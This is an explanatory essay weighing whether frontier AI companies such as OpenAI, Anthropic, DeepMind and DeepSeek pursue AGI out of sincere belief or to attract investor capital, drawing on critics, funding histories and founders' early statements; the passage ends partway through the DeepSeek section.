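# Do AI Companies Believe in AGI or Sell It? Sincere Conviction and Investor Capital as Drivers of the AI Race

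## What are the two explanations for why AI companies pursue AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not mention AGI in the company's stated purpose, which is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) documents statements by both companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, that AI of roughly this kind may arrive soon. Both companies have also raised more money than almost any private business before them.

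People explain AI companies' pursuit of AGI in two ways. Some think the companies' leaders believe what they say about AGI, and that the money followed the belief. Others think the talk of AGI persists because it brings in money. The two sides disagree partly because the terms they use are less precise than they sound.

### AGI, frontier labs and the race

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that definition, partly because it leaves out physical tasks. *A Definition of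 AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides that standard into ten abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. The difference matters to investors. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that beats people at most paid work. Such a system could compete for much of the world's wage bill, and an investor can try to put a price on that. A system that matches an educated adult on a battery of tests might earn a great deal or rather little. So two people can both sincerely predict AGI within five years and be predicting different things, and a speaker can mean a system that does well on tests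 while the listener imagines one that could do most paid work.

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its day. The word "lab" is left over from earlier years, when OpenAI, for example, published research and, by its own account, had "no products, no business, and no commercial revenue".

"AI race" is harder to define. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about states and doubt that a race to AGI is under way, define racing by motive: an actor races to AGI if its decisions about AI development are driven mainly by the aim of getting there before others. On that definition, a company that builds the same data centres purely for profit is not racing to AGI, which would settle by definition whether conviction or profit drives the race. It is safer to define an AI race by conduct, as a situation in which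 companies or states speed up their work on more capable AI because their rivals are doing so, whatever their ultimate goal.

People can end up in a race like this even if they would all prefer to go slower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument that advocates of racing rely on as a table of payoffs. If both parties hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each party does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because they leave out how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. But anyone who accepts the payoffs would race even without being greedy or reckless.

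### Why the work takes other people's money

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers using an enormous amount of text and other data, on thousands of specialised chips. Developers have found that more data and more computing power reliably produce a more capable model, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes the exponential growth in research spending to this pattern. A lab has to pay for chips, data centres, electricity and a small number of very highly paid researchers before it has anything to sell. OpenAI (2024) says it estimated in 2019 that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build AGI. By June 2026 it had raised more than $185 billion and was not close to making a profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*.

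The money came in roughly four stages. OpenAI first lived on donations, which included $137 million in cash and free or discounted computing. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which raised over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft, one of the big cloud companies that rent out computing power. Anthropic had almost no donation stage and quickly raised hundreds of millions of dollars, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts. Cloud and chip companies then brought in far larger sums. In early 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports these commitments and the newest round, described in its title. Public shareholders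 came last. Anthropic (2026) put the combined proceeds of its November listing and a private sale of shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others at about $119.5 billion before fees. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, citing its focus on safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise*.

It is not obvious that a lab needs this much outside money. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and has promised to spend about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) finds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still held $131 billion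 of it, and he judges the company profitable. On those numbers, the new capital is mostly for future purchases. Anthropic could probably fund its growth from its own revenue, only more slowly. It needs outside money because it wants to grow fast, and the rival explanations differ on why.

### Three accounts

According to the conviction explanation, the leaders of frontier labs sincerely expect AGI and raise capital because of that expectation. OpenAI's own account of its history fits this explanation well. Its founders started a nonprofit in 2015 with a vision that AGI "might really happen", and thought at the time that progress depended more on good ideas than on big computers. When they concluded that it depended on compute, donations could no longer cover the cost, and they went to investors.

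This account also predicts the fundraising, which is its great strength. If someone thinks that AGI is coming within a decade, that whoever gets there first will hold enormous power, and that the other likely winners are worse, they would raise as much money as they could. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* attributes something like this view to the labs' leaders, for whom winning is "tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity". OpenAI's charter contains a milder version of the reasoning: the company has to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The account doesn't require the leaders to be good people, since someone who wants AGI in order to dominate others also has to believe in it.

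The history OpenAI published in December 2024 is the best support for the conviction account, but it was part of an effort to raise money. OpenAI published it to explain why it wanted a corporate structure that would let it "raise the necessary capital with conventional terms".

On the capital account, talk of AGI exists mainly because it raises money, whatever the speakers believe. The account is much stronger because it doesn't require anyone to lie, though some critics do accuse the companies of cynical marketing. Suppose that ten years ago a hundred founders of AI companies had different, honest opinions about where the technology was going, and investors gave the most money to those who promised the most. Today, the only companies able to afford frontier models would be the ones whose founders talk about AGI, and all of those founders would be sincere. This is a selection effect, because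 the pattern comes from who gets funded and not from anyone changing their mind.

The size of the sums also supports the capital explanation. A company that has promised to spend many times its annual revenue must give investors some reason to expect that revenue to become enormous, and AGI is one such reason. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that stories of an AGI arms race justify aggressive investment and then lead to physical infrastructure, such as Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. But sales growth also gives investors a reason to expect enormous revenue. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months of 2026 was almost thirteen times what it had been a year earlier. An investor can buy the shares because of that growth alone and ignore the mission. If most investors do, then AGI talk is not what brings in the money, and the capital explanation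 depends on it doing so.

The third possibility, the reinforcement account, is that belief attracts money and money strengthens belief, so neither alone explains the race. Founders who expect AGI raise capital to buy compute, which yields a better model, and the better model makes the founders, their staff and their backers more confident that AGI is coming. Rivals notice and raise more themselves. In its 2024 history, OpenAI treated other companies' spending as a reason for its own, writing that the hundreds of billions of dollars major companies were investing in AI "show what it will really take for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission".

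Unlike the other two accounts, this one predicts that the race should accelerate even if nobody starts out greedier or more convinced than before, and that a collapse in either confidence or funding should reduce the other. It is also the easiest of the three to accept without enough evidence, since almost any history of a successful company contains some belief and some money. Supporting it requires evidence that money changed people's beliefs, which is harder to get than evidence that believers received money.

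Other motives surely matter too, including scientific curiosity, the status of being first, and rivalry between nations, especially the United States and China.

### Belief, truth, origin and function

Arguments about AGI and money tend to run together four questions about any given claim:

- Does the speaker believe it?
- Is it true?
- Why did the speaker come to believe it, and in particular, did the speaker's interests help?
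- Does saying it raise money?

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), a news report on the dispute between companies and university researchers, touches on the questions of belief, truth, origin and function. On function, Barfield writes that the companies' predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions going into hardware. On truth, he cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, though the survey is from early 2025 at the latest and the models have changed a good deal since. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, mainly doubts the executives' belief, suggesting that they exaggerate the danger of their products so that others will depend on them. On origin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge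 University suggests, without data, that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work at the companies pursuing them. All of these remarks could be correct at once.

All four questions can even get the answer yes about a single claim. Take the claim that sent OpenAI to investors in 2019, that models would keep improving with much more compute. Imagine an engineer who joins a lab that year unsure about it. Her colleagues are convinced, her shares will be worth a fortune if they are right, and within a year she is convinced as well, partly for those reasons. She says so to investors, who pay for a larger model, and the larger model is better. She believed the claim, it was true, her interests helped her to believe it, and it raised money. The engineer is invented, but the claim has held up well so far. (It is a much narrower claim than the claim that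 AGI is near.)

A critic who shows that AGI talk raises money has explained only what function the talk serves. A belief can be true even if its holder profits from it, but the profit makes the holder's conviction weaker evidence. If an engineer would have been convinced whether or not the evidence was good, an outsider can learn very little from her conviction and would do better to examine the models.

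### Why the answer matters

If belief drives the race, then evidence and argument might slow it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad bet even if much of what its advocates assume is true, including that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. A leader who sincerely holds those assumptions has much more reason to listen than one who talks about AGI because investors like to hear about it. If a leader of the second kind were persuaded, the investors could look for another.

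If capital drives the race, financial terms and law are the ways to influence it. Some measures are blunt, such as two proposals reported in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US public fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres. Other measures work inside a single company. Since OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit that oversees the business can halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring closely, counts this power among the results in its *November update*, but warns that how OpenAI uses the new structure may matter more than its legal form.

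Neither argument nor financial pressure is sure to work, even if the matching account is right. Someone who becomes convinced that AGI is near and dangerous may speed up to keep a less scrupulous competitor from getting it first. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that the industry carried on after more than 33,000 people signed a call for a moratorium in March 2023. This fits the capital account, but frightened believers who distrust each other would have carried on as well. A tax or a fund in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue, and a believer short of money will look for it there. On the reinforcement account, pressure on either belief or funding should have more effect than it seems to at first, because weakening either one also weakens the other.

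## Why do critics say that AGI is mainly a story for raising capital?

*AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument that AGI is mainly a story for raising capital. Merchant wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies. The paper opens with an exchange from the spring of 2019, when a journalist asked Sam Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman said that the company had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might get some. It had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said he really believed it.

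### A company with nothing to sell

Merchant's argument runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI spent its first years without a business model, so it had little except its mission to offer investors, recruits and the press.
2. After years of very low interest rates, investors would pay for a grand story without a business plan, as they had with Uber and WeWork.
3. OpenAI talked about AGI most when it needed money or good publicity.
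4. So AGI works as a device for attracting investment, staff and customers, and by 2024 it had become "purely a marketing term".

Critics can make this argument even if the founders are sincere. Merchant thinks Altman's 2019 answer was honest. He says many founders clearly believe in the risks they describe, but he calls their belief "immaterial" because talking about those risks helps sell the product either way.

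Most of the critics' evidence concerns when OpenAI emphasized AGI. When it launched in 2015, it spoke of "human-level AI". It made AGI central in its charter of April 2018, two months after announcing the departure of Elon Musk, probably its largest donor. In July 2019 it announced $1 billion from Microsoft under a headline about building "beneficial AGI". In July 2024 it drew up a five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI and planned to show it to investors. At the time, Goldman Sachs and the investment firm Sequoia Capital were publishing doubts about whether AI spending would pay off.

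The pattern is suggestive, but Merchant chose the moments himself, and OpenAI needed money in most of these years, so almost any announcement would have come close to a fundraising effort. OpenAI's leaders also say they concluded in early 2017 that AGI would need far more money, which would explain why they started talking about both at around the same time.

The largest deal in Merchant's timeline doesn't fit well either. OpenAI and Microsoft's January 2023 announcement of a $10 billion partnership did not mention AGI. Merchant notes this and points out that ChatGPT was then spreading extremely fast. Two months later, Microsoft researchers published a paper claiming to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. But if both mentioning AGI and omitting it count as evidence of marketing, we can't learn much from the timing. The record better supports the more modest claim that OpenAI relied on the promise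 of AGI to raise money while it had little else to offer, and relied on it less once it had a popular product.

Merchant's explanation of Microsoft's motives also weakens his case, because an executive who thought AGI was a fantasy could still have signed the deal. Microsoft could put OpenAI's technology into its own products, take a share of OpenAI's sales, provide much of its investment as credit for its own cloud service, and protect itself against Google and Facebook.

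The argument is stronger for customers and recruits. A manager who wants to cut labour costs would like to buy the kind of system that OpenAI's charter describes, which Merchant compares to the old dream of the fully automated factory. In a November 2015 email, Musk wanted the launch announcement to appeal to the general public because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us", with a longer version for recruiting. The email is good evidence that the founders thought about how to present their mission, but it doesn't show that they made the mission up.

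### Promises that nobody can check

Merchant explains how talk of AGI helped one company, and the AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about the whole industry in a 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI. Companies say that AGI is close and that if one of them doesn't build it, another will. This makes holding back seem pointless to anyone who accepts it, so investors keep funding the companies and governments don't intervene. A few firms control the data and computing power that the companies' method requires, so the belief that AGI is inevitable brings those firms money whether or not AGI ever arrives. The belief can also be used to excuse AI's harms. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate on the ground that AGI is more likely than people to solve climate change.

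This argument is harder to answer than Merchant's because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But it holds only while people find the promise plausible, and the chapter describes a case where they stopped. In the 1980s, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, an attempt at general advances in the field. The programme failed, and the government eventually stopped funding it.

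*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that speculation about AGI can go on for much longer than ordinary hype, which is about a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. The promoters of AGI have no agreed definition of it, no settled list of uses, no fixed date and no clear account of how it would make a profit, so no particular failure counts against them. Venture capitalists like this vagueness, because a technology that might do anything might take over any market, and they encourage founders to overpromise. The paper puts nuclear fusion and quantum computing in the same class of long-lasting hype.

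The point about definitions is good, but the point about dates is weaker because the paper itself quotes several. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Dario Amodei said that it could come as early as 2026, or much later. We will soon be able to check Legg's estimate, if people can agree on what would count as AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved when it could produce $100 billion in profits. Critics fairly cite this as a sign that the definition serves commercial ends, but profits can be measured, so the example also weakens their point about definitions.

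*Deep Hype* also claims that forecasts often move with funding cycles. That would be strong evidence that AGI is mainly a story for raising capital, but the paper is theoretical and does not compare the forecasts with funding rounds.

If vague promises about the distant future were enough to sustain investment, fusion companies should have raised sums like OpenAI's, but they have raised a tiny fraction as much. Fusion has no product like ChatGPT, which 100 million people started using almost immediately. *Deep Hype* partly concedes this when it says that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI, but that progress is also a reason to believe in AGI.

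### Performers and believers

Critics disagree about whether the people who talk about AGI mean it. In *AGI Discourse as Kayfabe*, Diehl says that they "are not sincere" and that the whole discussion is a performance, like kayfabe, the custom among professional wrestlers of presenting staged fights as real. He argues that because nobody can say exactly what AGI is, anyone can claim to be getting closer to it. He also thinks nearly everyone gains by playing along: investors find deals, the media find readers, researchers find grants, and even the critics find an audience. People with the expertise to object, he says, often have careers that depend on the story.

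Diehl's reasons explain why a doubter might keep quiet, but they don't show that the industry's leaders are doubters. Later in the essay he softens his claim, describing the system as "less a conscious deception" than a framework that reinforces itself and allowing that participants range from true believers to cynics. That version is much more plausible, but it is no longer really an accusation of insincerity.

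The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and later spoke to many of its workers. In a 2025 interview, rebroadcast as Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she describes fervent belief in AGI. When OpenAI adopted AGI as its goal, she says, scientists looked down on the term, so the company attracted the few people who already believed in it. They split into "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Both groups think AGI is coming soon and conclude that they must control it themselves. On Hao's account, sincere belief leads people to concentrate power. She also compares the companies to empires, telling The Intercept (2026) that both gather economic might by exploiting enormous amounts of labour.

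Hao calls the movement quasi-religious because the believers could not explain to her how their predictions would come true. She asked one boomer how AGI would feed people who have no food. He eventually suggested cash payouts, and she asked who would pay them. Her criticism of his politics is fair, but he might have had better reasons for expecting AGI than for expecting it to end hunger. Hao says the doomers expect AGI because they think human intelligence is a kind of computation, so enough data and computing power will reproduce it. Many cognitive scientists would accept that intelligence is a kind of computation, but it is uncertain whether more data and computing power will be enough to reproduce it.

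She portrays Altman as more calculating than his staff. In her account, he started late and could not match Google's money, so he chose a nonprofit with a compelling mission to attract talent and goodwill. She quotes a 2013 blog post in which he wrote that "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company", though the post is about start-ups in general and predates OpenAI by two years. Still, if she is right about him, a strategist can run a company full of believers, and asking whether "OpenAI" is sincere ignores the difference between him and his staff.

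In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI vary to suit whoever is offering them. OpenAI defines it in terms of paid work, Microsoft in terms of profits, and Mark Zuckerberg says he has no short definition. They conclude that AGI is a vague promise of abundance that helps executives avoid accountability while they collect private capital and public money. Some of their examples don't support this. They report that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, where investors weren't the audience. And Stargate, the largest project they mention, runs on private investment rather than public money, as Hao points out.

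Other critics say the believers are wrong. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality" and sees parallels with conspiracy thinking. People who hold conspiracy theories usually believe them, so the comparison implies that the industry is mistaken. According to Lawfare, the writer Adam Becker also takes AI's prophets seriously but argues that they are badly mistaken.

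### From effect to motive

If a cancer researcher says a cure is possible and donations follow, we wouldn't conclude from this alone that she said it for the donations. We might if she told her colleagues something different, or mentioned the cure only when a grant was due. Critics of the AI companies have looked for similar evidence. Merchant uses a timeline to try to show that talk of AGI appears when money is short. He also raises the possibility that Musk was privately worried about missing a business opportunity rather than about AI safety.

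*AGI Hype*, a forum post, argues that talk of AGI is a marketing strategy, a fundraising tool and a distraction for policymakers, but concedes that "it is impossible to present evidence on their intentions". That concession goes too far, because Musk's email is evidence of an intention. A private message in which an executive laughed at the idea of AGI would be better evidence, but neither Diehl nor Merchant produces one.

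Some critics argue that investors select for founders with ambitious views of AGI, whatever the founders' motives. These critics need to show that founders with more modest views failed to get funding, but they mostly study the companies that succeeded.

### Does warning of catastrophe help to sell shares?

Merchant argues that AI companies help sell their product by warning that it might destroy humanity. He reasons that a system powerful enough to be dangerous is powerful enough to be worth buying, and that a company that worries about the danger looks like the one to trust with it. His best example is a text generator that OpenAI showed to reporters in February 2019 but withheld from the public as too dangerous. The story brought OpenAI more attention than anything since its launch. A month later the company announced its for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

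Other critics say that warnings about AGI also have political effects. The AI Now Institute thinks the warnings lead people to overestimate today's systems and to see AI as an arms race with China. *Deep Hype* calls them "wishful worries", imagined threats that draw attention away from present harms. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, finds it suspicious that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, according to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*.

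*AGI Hype* presents the political argument as a table of payoffs. Lawmakers can focus on AGI or on today's narrower AI. If AGI arrives, the consequences for the industry are unclear whichever they choose. If it doesn't, rules for today's AI would limit the companies' power, while a focus on AGI would leave their current products lightly regulated. It is therefore rational for the companies to keep lawmakers focused on AGI, whether or not they believe it is coming.

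The table assumes that laws written with AGI in mind would do the companies little harm, but that depends on the law. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which would have hurt OpenAI immediately, even if AGI never came. A commenter on the post raises a different objection, believing that AGI is close and could cause extinction, and that companies should therefore stop building it. The commenter complains that policymakers hear the warning but ignore the conclusion, and argues that other people's dishonest reasons for predicting AGI don't change the evidence for it. The post's author replies that lawmakers should weigh research from the whole field instead of relying on Altman, and the two views are compatible.

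Unlike lawmakers, investors in an AI company share the cost of its lawsuits, its delays and any regulation that fear of AI produces. A warning about AI will attract them only if it suggests that the product is valuable and that the company can keep it under control. Merchant's account of Google supports this. Google had a comparable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but held it back, partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. Merchant thinks OpenAI escaped the same reaction because it had spent years building an image as a careful custodian. If so, that image is what attracted investors, and the danger by itself was a liability.

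People with no AI model to sell give the same warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a pause was not enough and that developers should shut everything down. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, though he was already corresponding with Musk about AI.

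The marketing argument is plausible for press coverage and recruitment, but it is a guess for share sales, because none of these writers measures whether a warning changed what an investor was willing to pay.

### What survives the gains of 2025 and 2026

When Merchant was writing, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $3.4 billion and Anthropic expected about $850 million for the year. He could easily imagine companies cancelling their subscriptions once the trial periods ended. Anthropic's revenue has since reached tens of billions of dollars. Merchant's description of a company with a story instead of a business fits OpenAI in 2019, but it doesn't fit either company now.

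His doubts about the scale of the spending have held up better. He cites an estimate by Sequoia's David Cahn that the AI industry would need $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its investments. Anthropic's spending commitments are still many times its revenue, so investors are paying for future revenue, whether or not they expect it to come from AGI.

The argument of critics who said there was no evidence for AGI has weakened more. In 2025 the AI Now Institute saw "little proof, beyond speculation" of how far the next advance would go. It complained that companies were judging how close they were to AGI by narrow tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest part of that test, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The institute was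 right that a test with definite answers can't show whether a system could run a hospital or cure a disease. But Hao's 2025 claim that there was no scientific evidence that anyone could build AGI is now much harder to defend, as is Heaven's phrase "unmoored from reality".

The argument about power doesn't depend on AGI being a myth. The AI Now Institute says AGI would further concentrate power in the few companies that control data and computing resources. If the believers are right, Hao's question of who gave them the authority to build AGI becomes more urgent.

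## Did belief in AGI come before the money, and does it exist without it?

Merchant's timeline starts with OpenAI's launch in 2015. Several people who later ran frontier labs were talking about human-level AI before that, when the subject was more likely to embarrass a researcher than make him rich. If they already believed in AGI then, they didn't invent the belief to make money. Money could still have sustained the belief or determined which believers we hear about now, so it also helps to look at companies that had belief without outside money, or the reverse.

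### Before AGI could raise large sums

Shane Legg was forecasting human-level AI before he co-founded DeepMind. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a December blog post, gives his estimate as 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He based this partly on the expectation that computers performing 10^18 calculations a second would be common by 2020, but the first to reach that speed on the standard test arrived in 2022. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. He also expected a "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems it had not seen before. No single system did all of that by the end of 2019.

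His main forecast has barely moved since. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives a 50% chance that an agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people do by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later. Between the two forecasts, DeepMind went from an idea to a division of one of the richest companies in the world. *Deep Hype* claims that forecasts often move with funding cycles, but this one didn't. Legg is only one forecaster, though, and someone known for a date has a reason to stick to it. "Minimal AGI" may also be an easier target than the one he had in mind in 2009.

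Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That August, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco about approaches to building AGI. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes him stalling before the word "AGI", as though he had only just realised he was saying it aloud. Hodson is interpreting a nervous speaker, but Karen Hao heard that scientists still had contempt for the term five years later, which fits his reading.

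Hassabis was speaking to a friendlier audience than most at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expect machines to overtake human intelligence. Millicosm's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Legg had brought him to America to look for money. At the summit Legg introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist and co-founder of PayPal. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), Hassabis came to a party at Thiel's house planning to talk to him about chess. He told Thiel how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same. Thiel then invested in DeepMind.

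In 2010, talk of AGI could attract money, but from very few people. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history says that Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because it was a contrarian bet, but that by late 2012 he would invest no more because it had become too expensive and mainstream. Most investors passed. Tremendous (2026), an investor's blog, argues that their decision was wrong but made sense at the time. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who became a funder of AI risk research, corrected the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that he had stayed out of the first round. His fund joined two later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

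DeepMind was running short of money when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Facebook had offered more. According to the LessWrong review's summary of Mallaby's account, Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. His dislike of fundraising was an ordinary reason to sell, but taking the lower offer is harder to explain if AGI was a story for raising money. However, Hassabis spoke to Mallaby for the book, and founders tend to remember their own motives favourably.

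### Altman, OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic

In early 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and had no AI company. His post *Machine intelligence, part 1* contains the famous line that superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The post's opening is better evidence than that line. Altman had planned to write only about what to do about the danger, but after showing drafts to a few people he realized he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. *Technology predictions*, on the same blog, lists experts who were wrong about the future, such as the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power. It ends with a 2015 prediction from "many otherwise smart people" that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous".

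Those readers were not about to give Altman billions of dollars for an AI lab. But by siding with Rutherford's critics, he was also telling investors that he saw what others missed, and he knew a great deal about what investors like. That June he said in public that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. He evidently had no trouble thinking about both the danger and the business months before OpenAI existed.

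OpenAI didn't use the word AGI in its founding announcement of December 2015. It promised to advance "digital intelligence" in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". Its backers, Thiel among them, pledged $1 billion to a nonprofit that could never pay them a return. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog post from the following week, took the founders at their word and argued that if superhuman AI is as dangerous as they feared, sharing it with everyone is like sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI support both sides. Altman proposed in June 2015 that the mission be to create "the first general AI", and Musk wrote in December that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent.

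Almost nine years after the founding, Altman wrote in a post copied by Bored Reading that he and his colleagues started OpenAI "because we believed that AGI was possible". The 2015 posts are much better evidence that they believed this, because by the time Altman wrote the later post, OpenAI had raised billions of dollars on the strength of that belief.

The people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 have a different record. They committed early and in detail to scaling, the idea that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Dario Amodei has said that he wrote an internal document about it in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", but that is also a recollection. The dated evidence is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 paper that Amodei wrote with colleagues including three other future founders of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan,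 Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. The team trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next word. When they balanced model size and the amount of data sensibly, the loss fell roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore reduces the loss by about 11%.

Anyone who believed this formula, and also believed that a low enough loss would amount to general intelligence, had to conclude that AGI would be extremely expensive. The second belief is a big step, because the formula predicts errors in guessing the next word, not abilities. For the founders of Anthropic, the conviction and the need for capital came at the same time. It is also less clear for them than for Legg that the belief came before the money. The paper came out before Anthropic raised its first $124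 million, in a round that Tallinn led, but half a year after Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI, where all four then worked. Only Amodei's 2017 document, if he remembers the date correctly, predates Microsoft's investment.

### What early belief can prove

Legg, Hassabis and Altman were all on the record as expecting AGI before there were large funding rounds to justify. This is enough to reject the crudest version of the capital account, in which somebody invented the expectation to raise money. Scientists and investors thought the idea silly, so expressing it modestly hurt their reputations, and someone who only wanted to be respected in 2010 would have called his work machine learning.

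The founders' early belief in AGI doesn't show that they still mean what they say. Altman told an interviewer in November 2023 that he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and that we were heading towards the best world ever. Perhaps he had learned something from eight years of building the systems, or perhaps his older view had become inconvenient now that he ran a company with customers. We can't tell which from his 2015 posts, and they are even weaker evidence about the thousands of people who joined the labs after 2020, when jobs there had become very well paid.

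If investors chose founders who already believed in AGI, we would also see belief come before the money, so early belief can't separate the conviction account from this version of the capital account. To tell them apart, we would need to know about the founders investors turned down, and whether investors were funding belief in AGI or something that accompanied it, such as talent. Thiel's investment in DeepMind is a small piece of evidence for selection, because he met its founders through a conference for believers and liked the bet partly because so few people would take it.

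### DeepSeek, which paid its own way until 2026

DeepSeek is a Chinese lab that alarmed investors in American AI in January 2025 with a cheap and capable model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer first built a cluster of 1,100 graphics chips for about 200 million yuan, then in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, one of about 10,000 chips for 1 billion yuan. Fortune (2025) quotes one of Liang's business partners as saying "We didn't take him seriously" when "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" talked about a 10,000-chip cluster.

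In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", and it set up DeepSeek a month later. Liang told the journalist Yu Lili 于丽丽 (2023) in his first interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, "We're going to do AGI." When she pressed him for a commercial reason, he said that they probably couldn't find one, because basic research isn't profitable. High-Flyer was funding the work. Liang had also told venture capitalists that he was aiming for AGI, without success. They wanted quick products and a way to cash out, so he thought it would be hard to get money from them.

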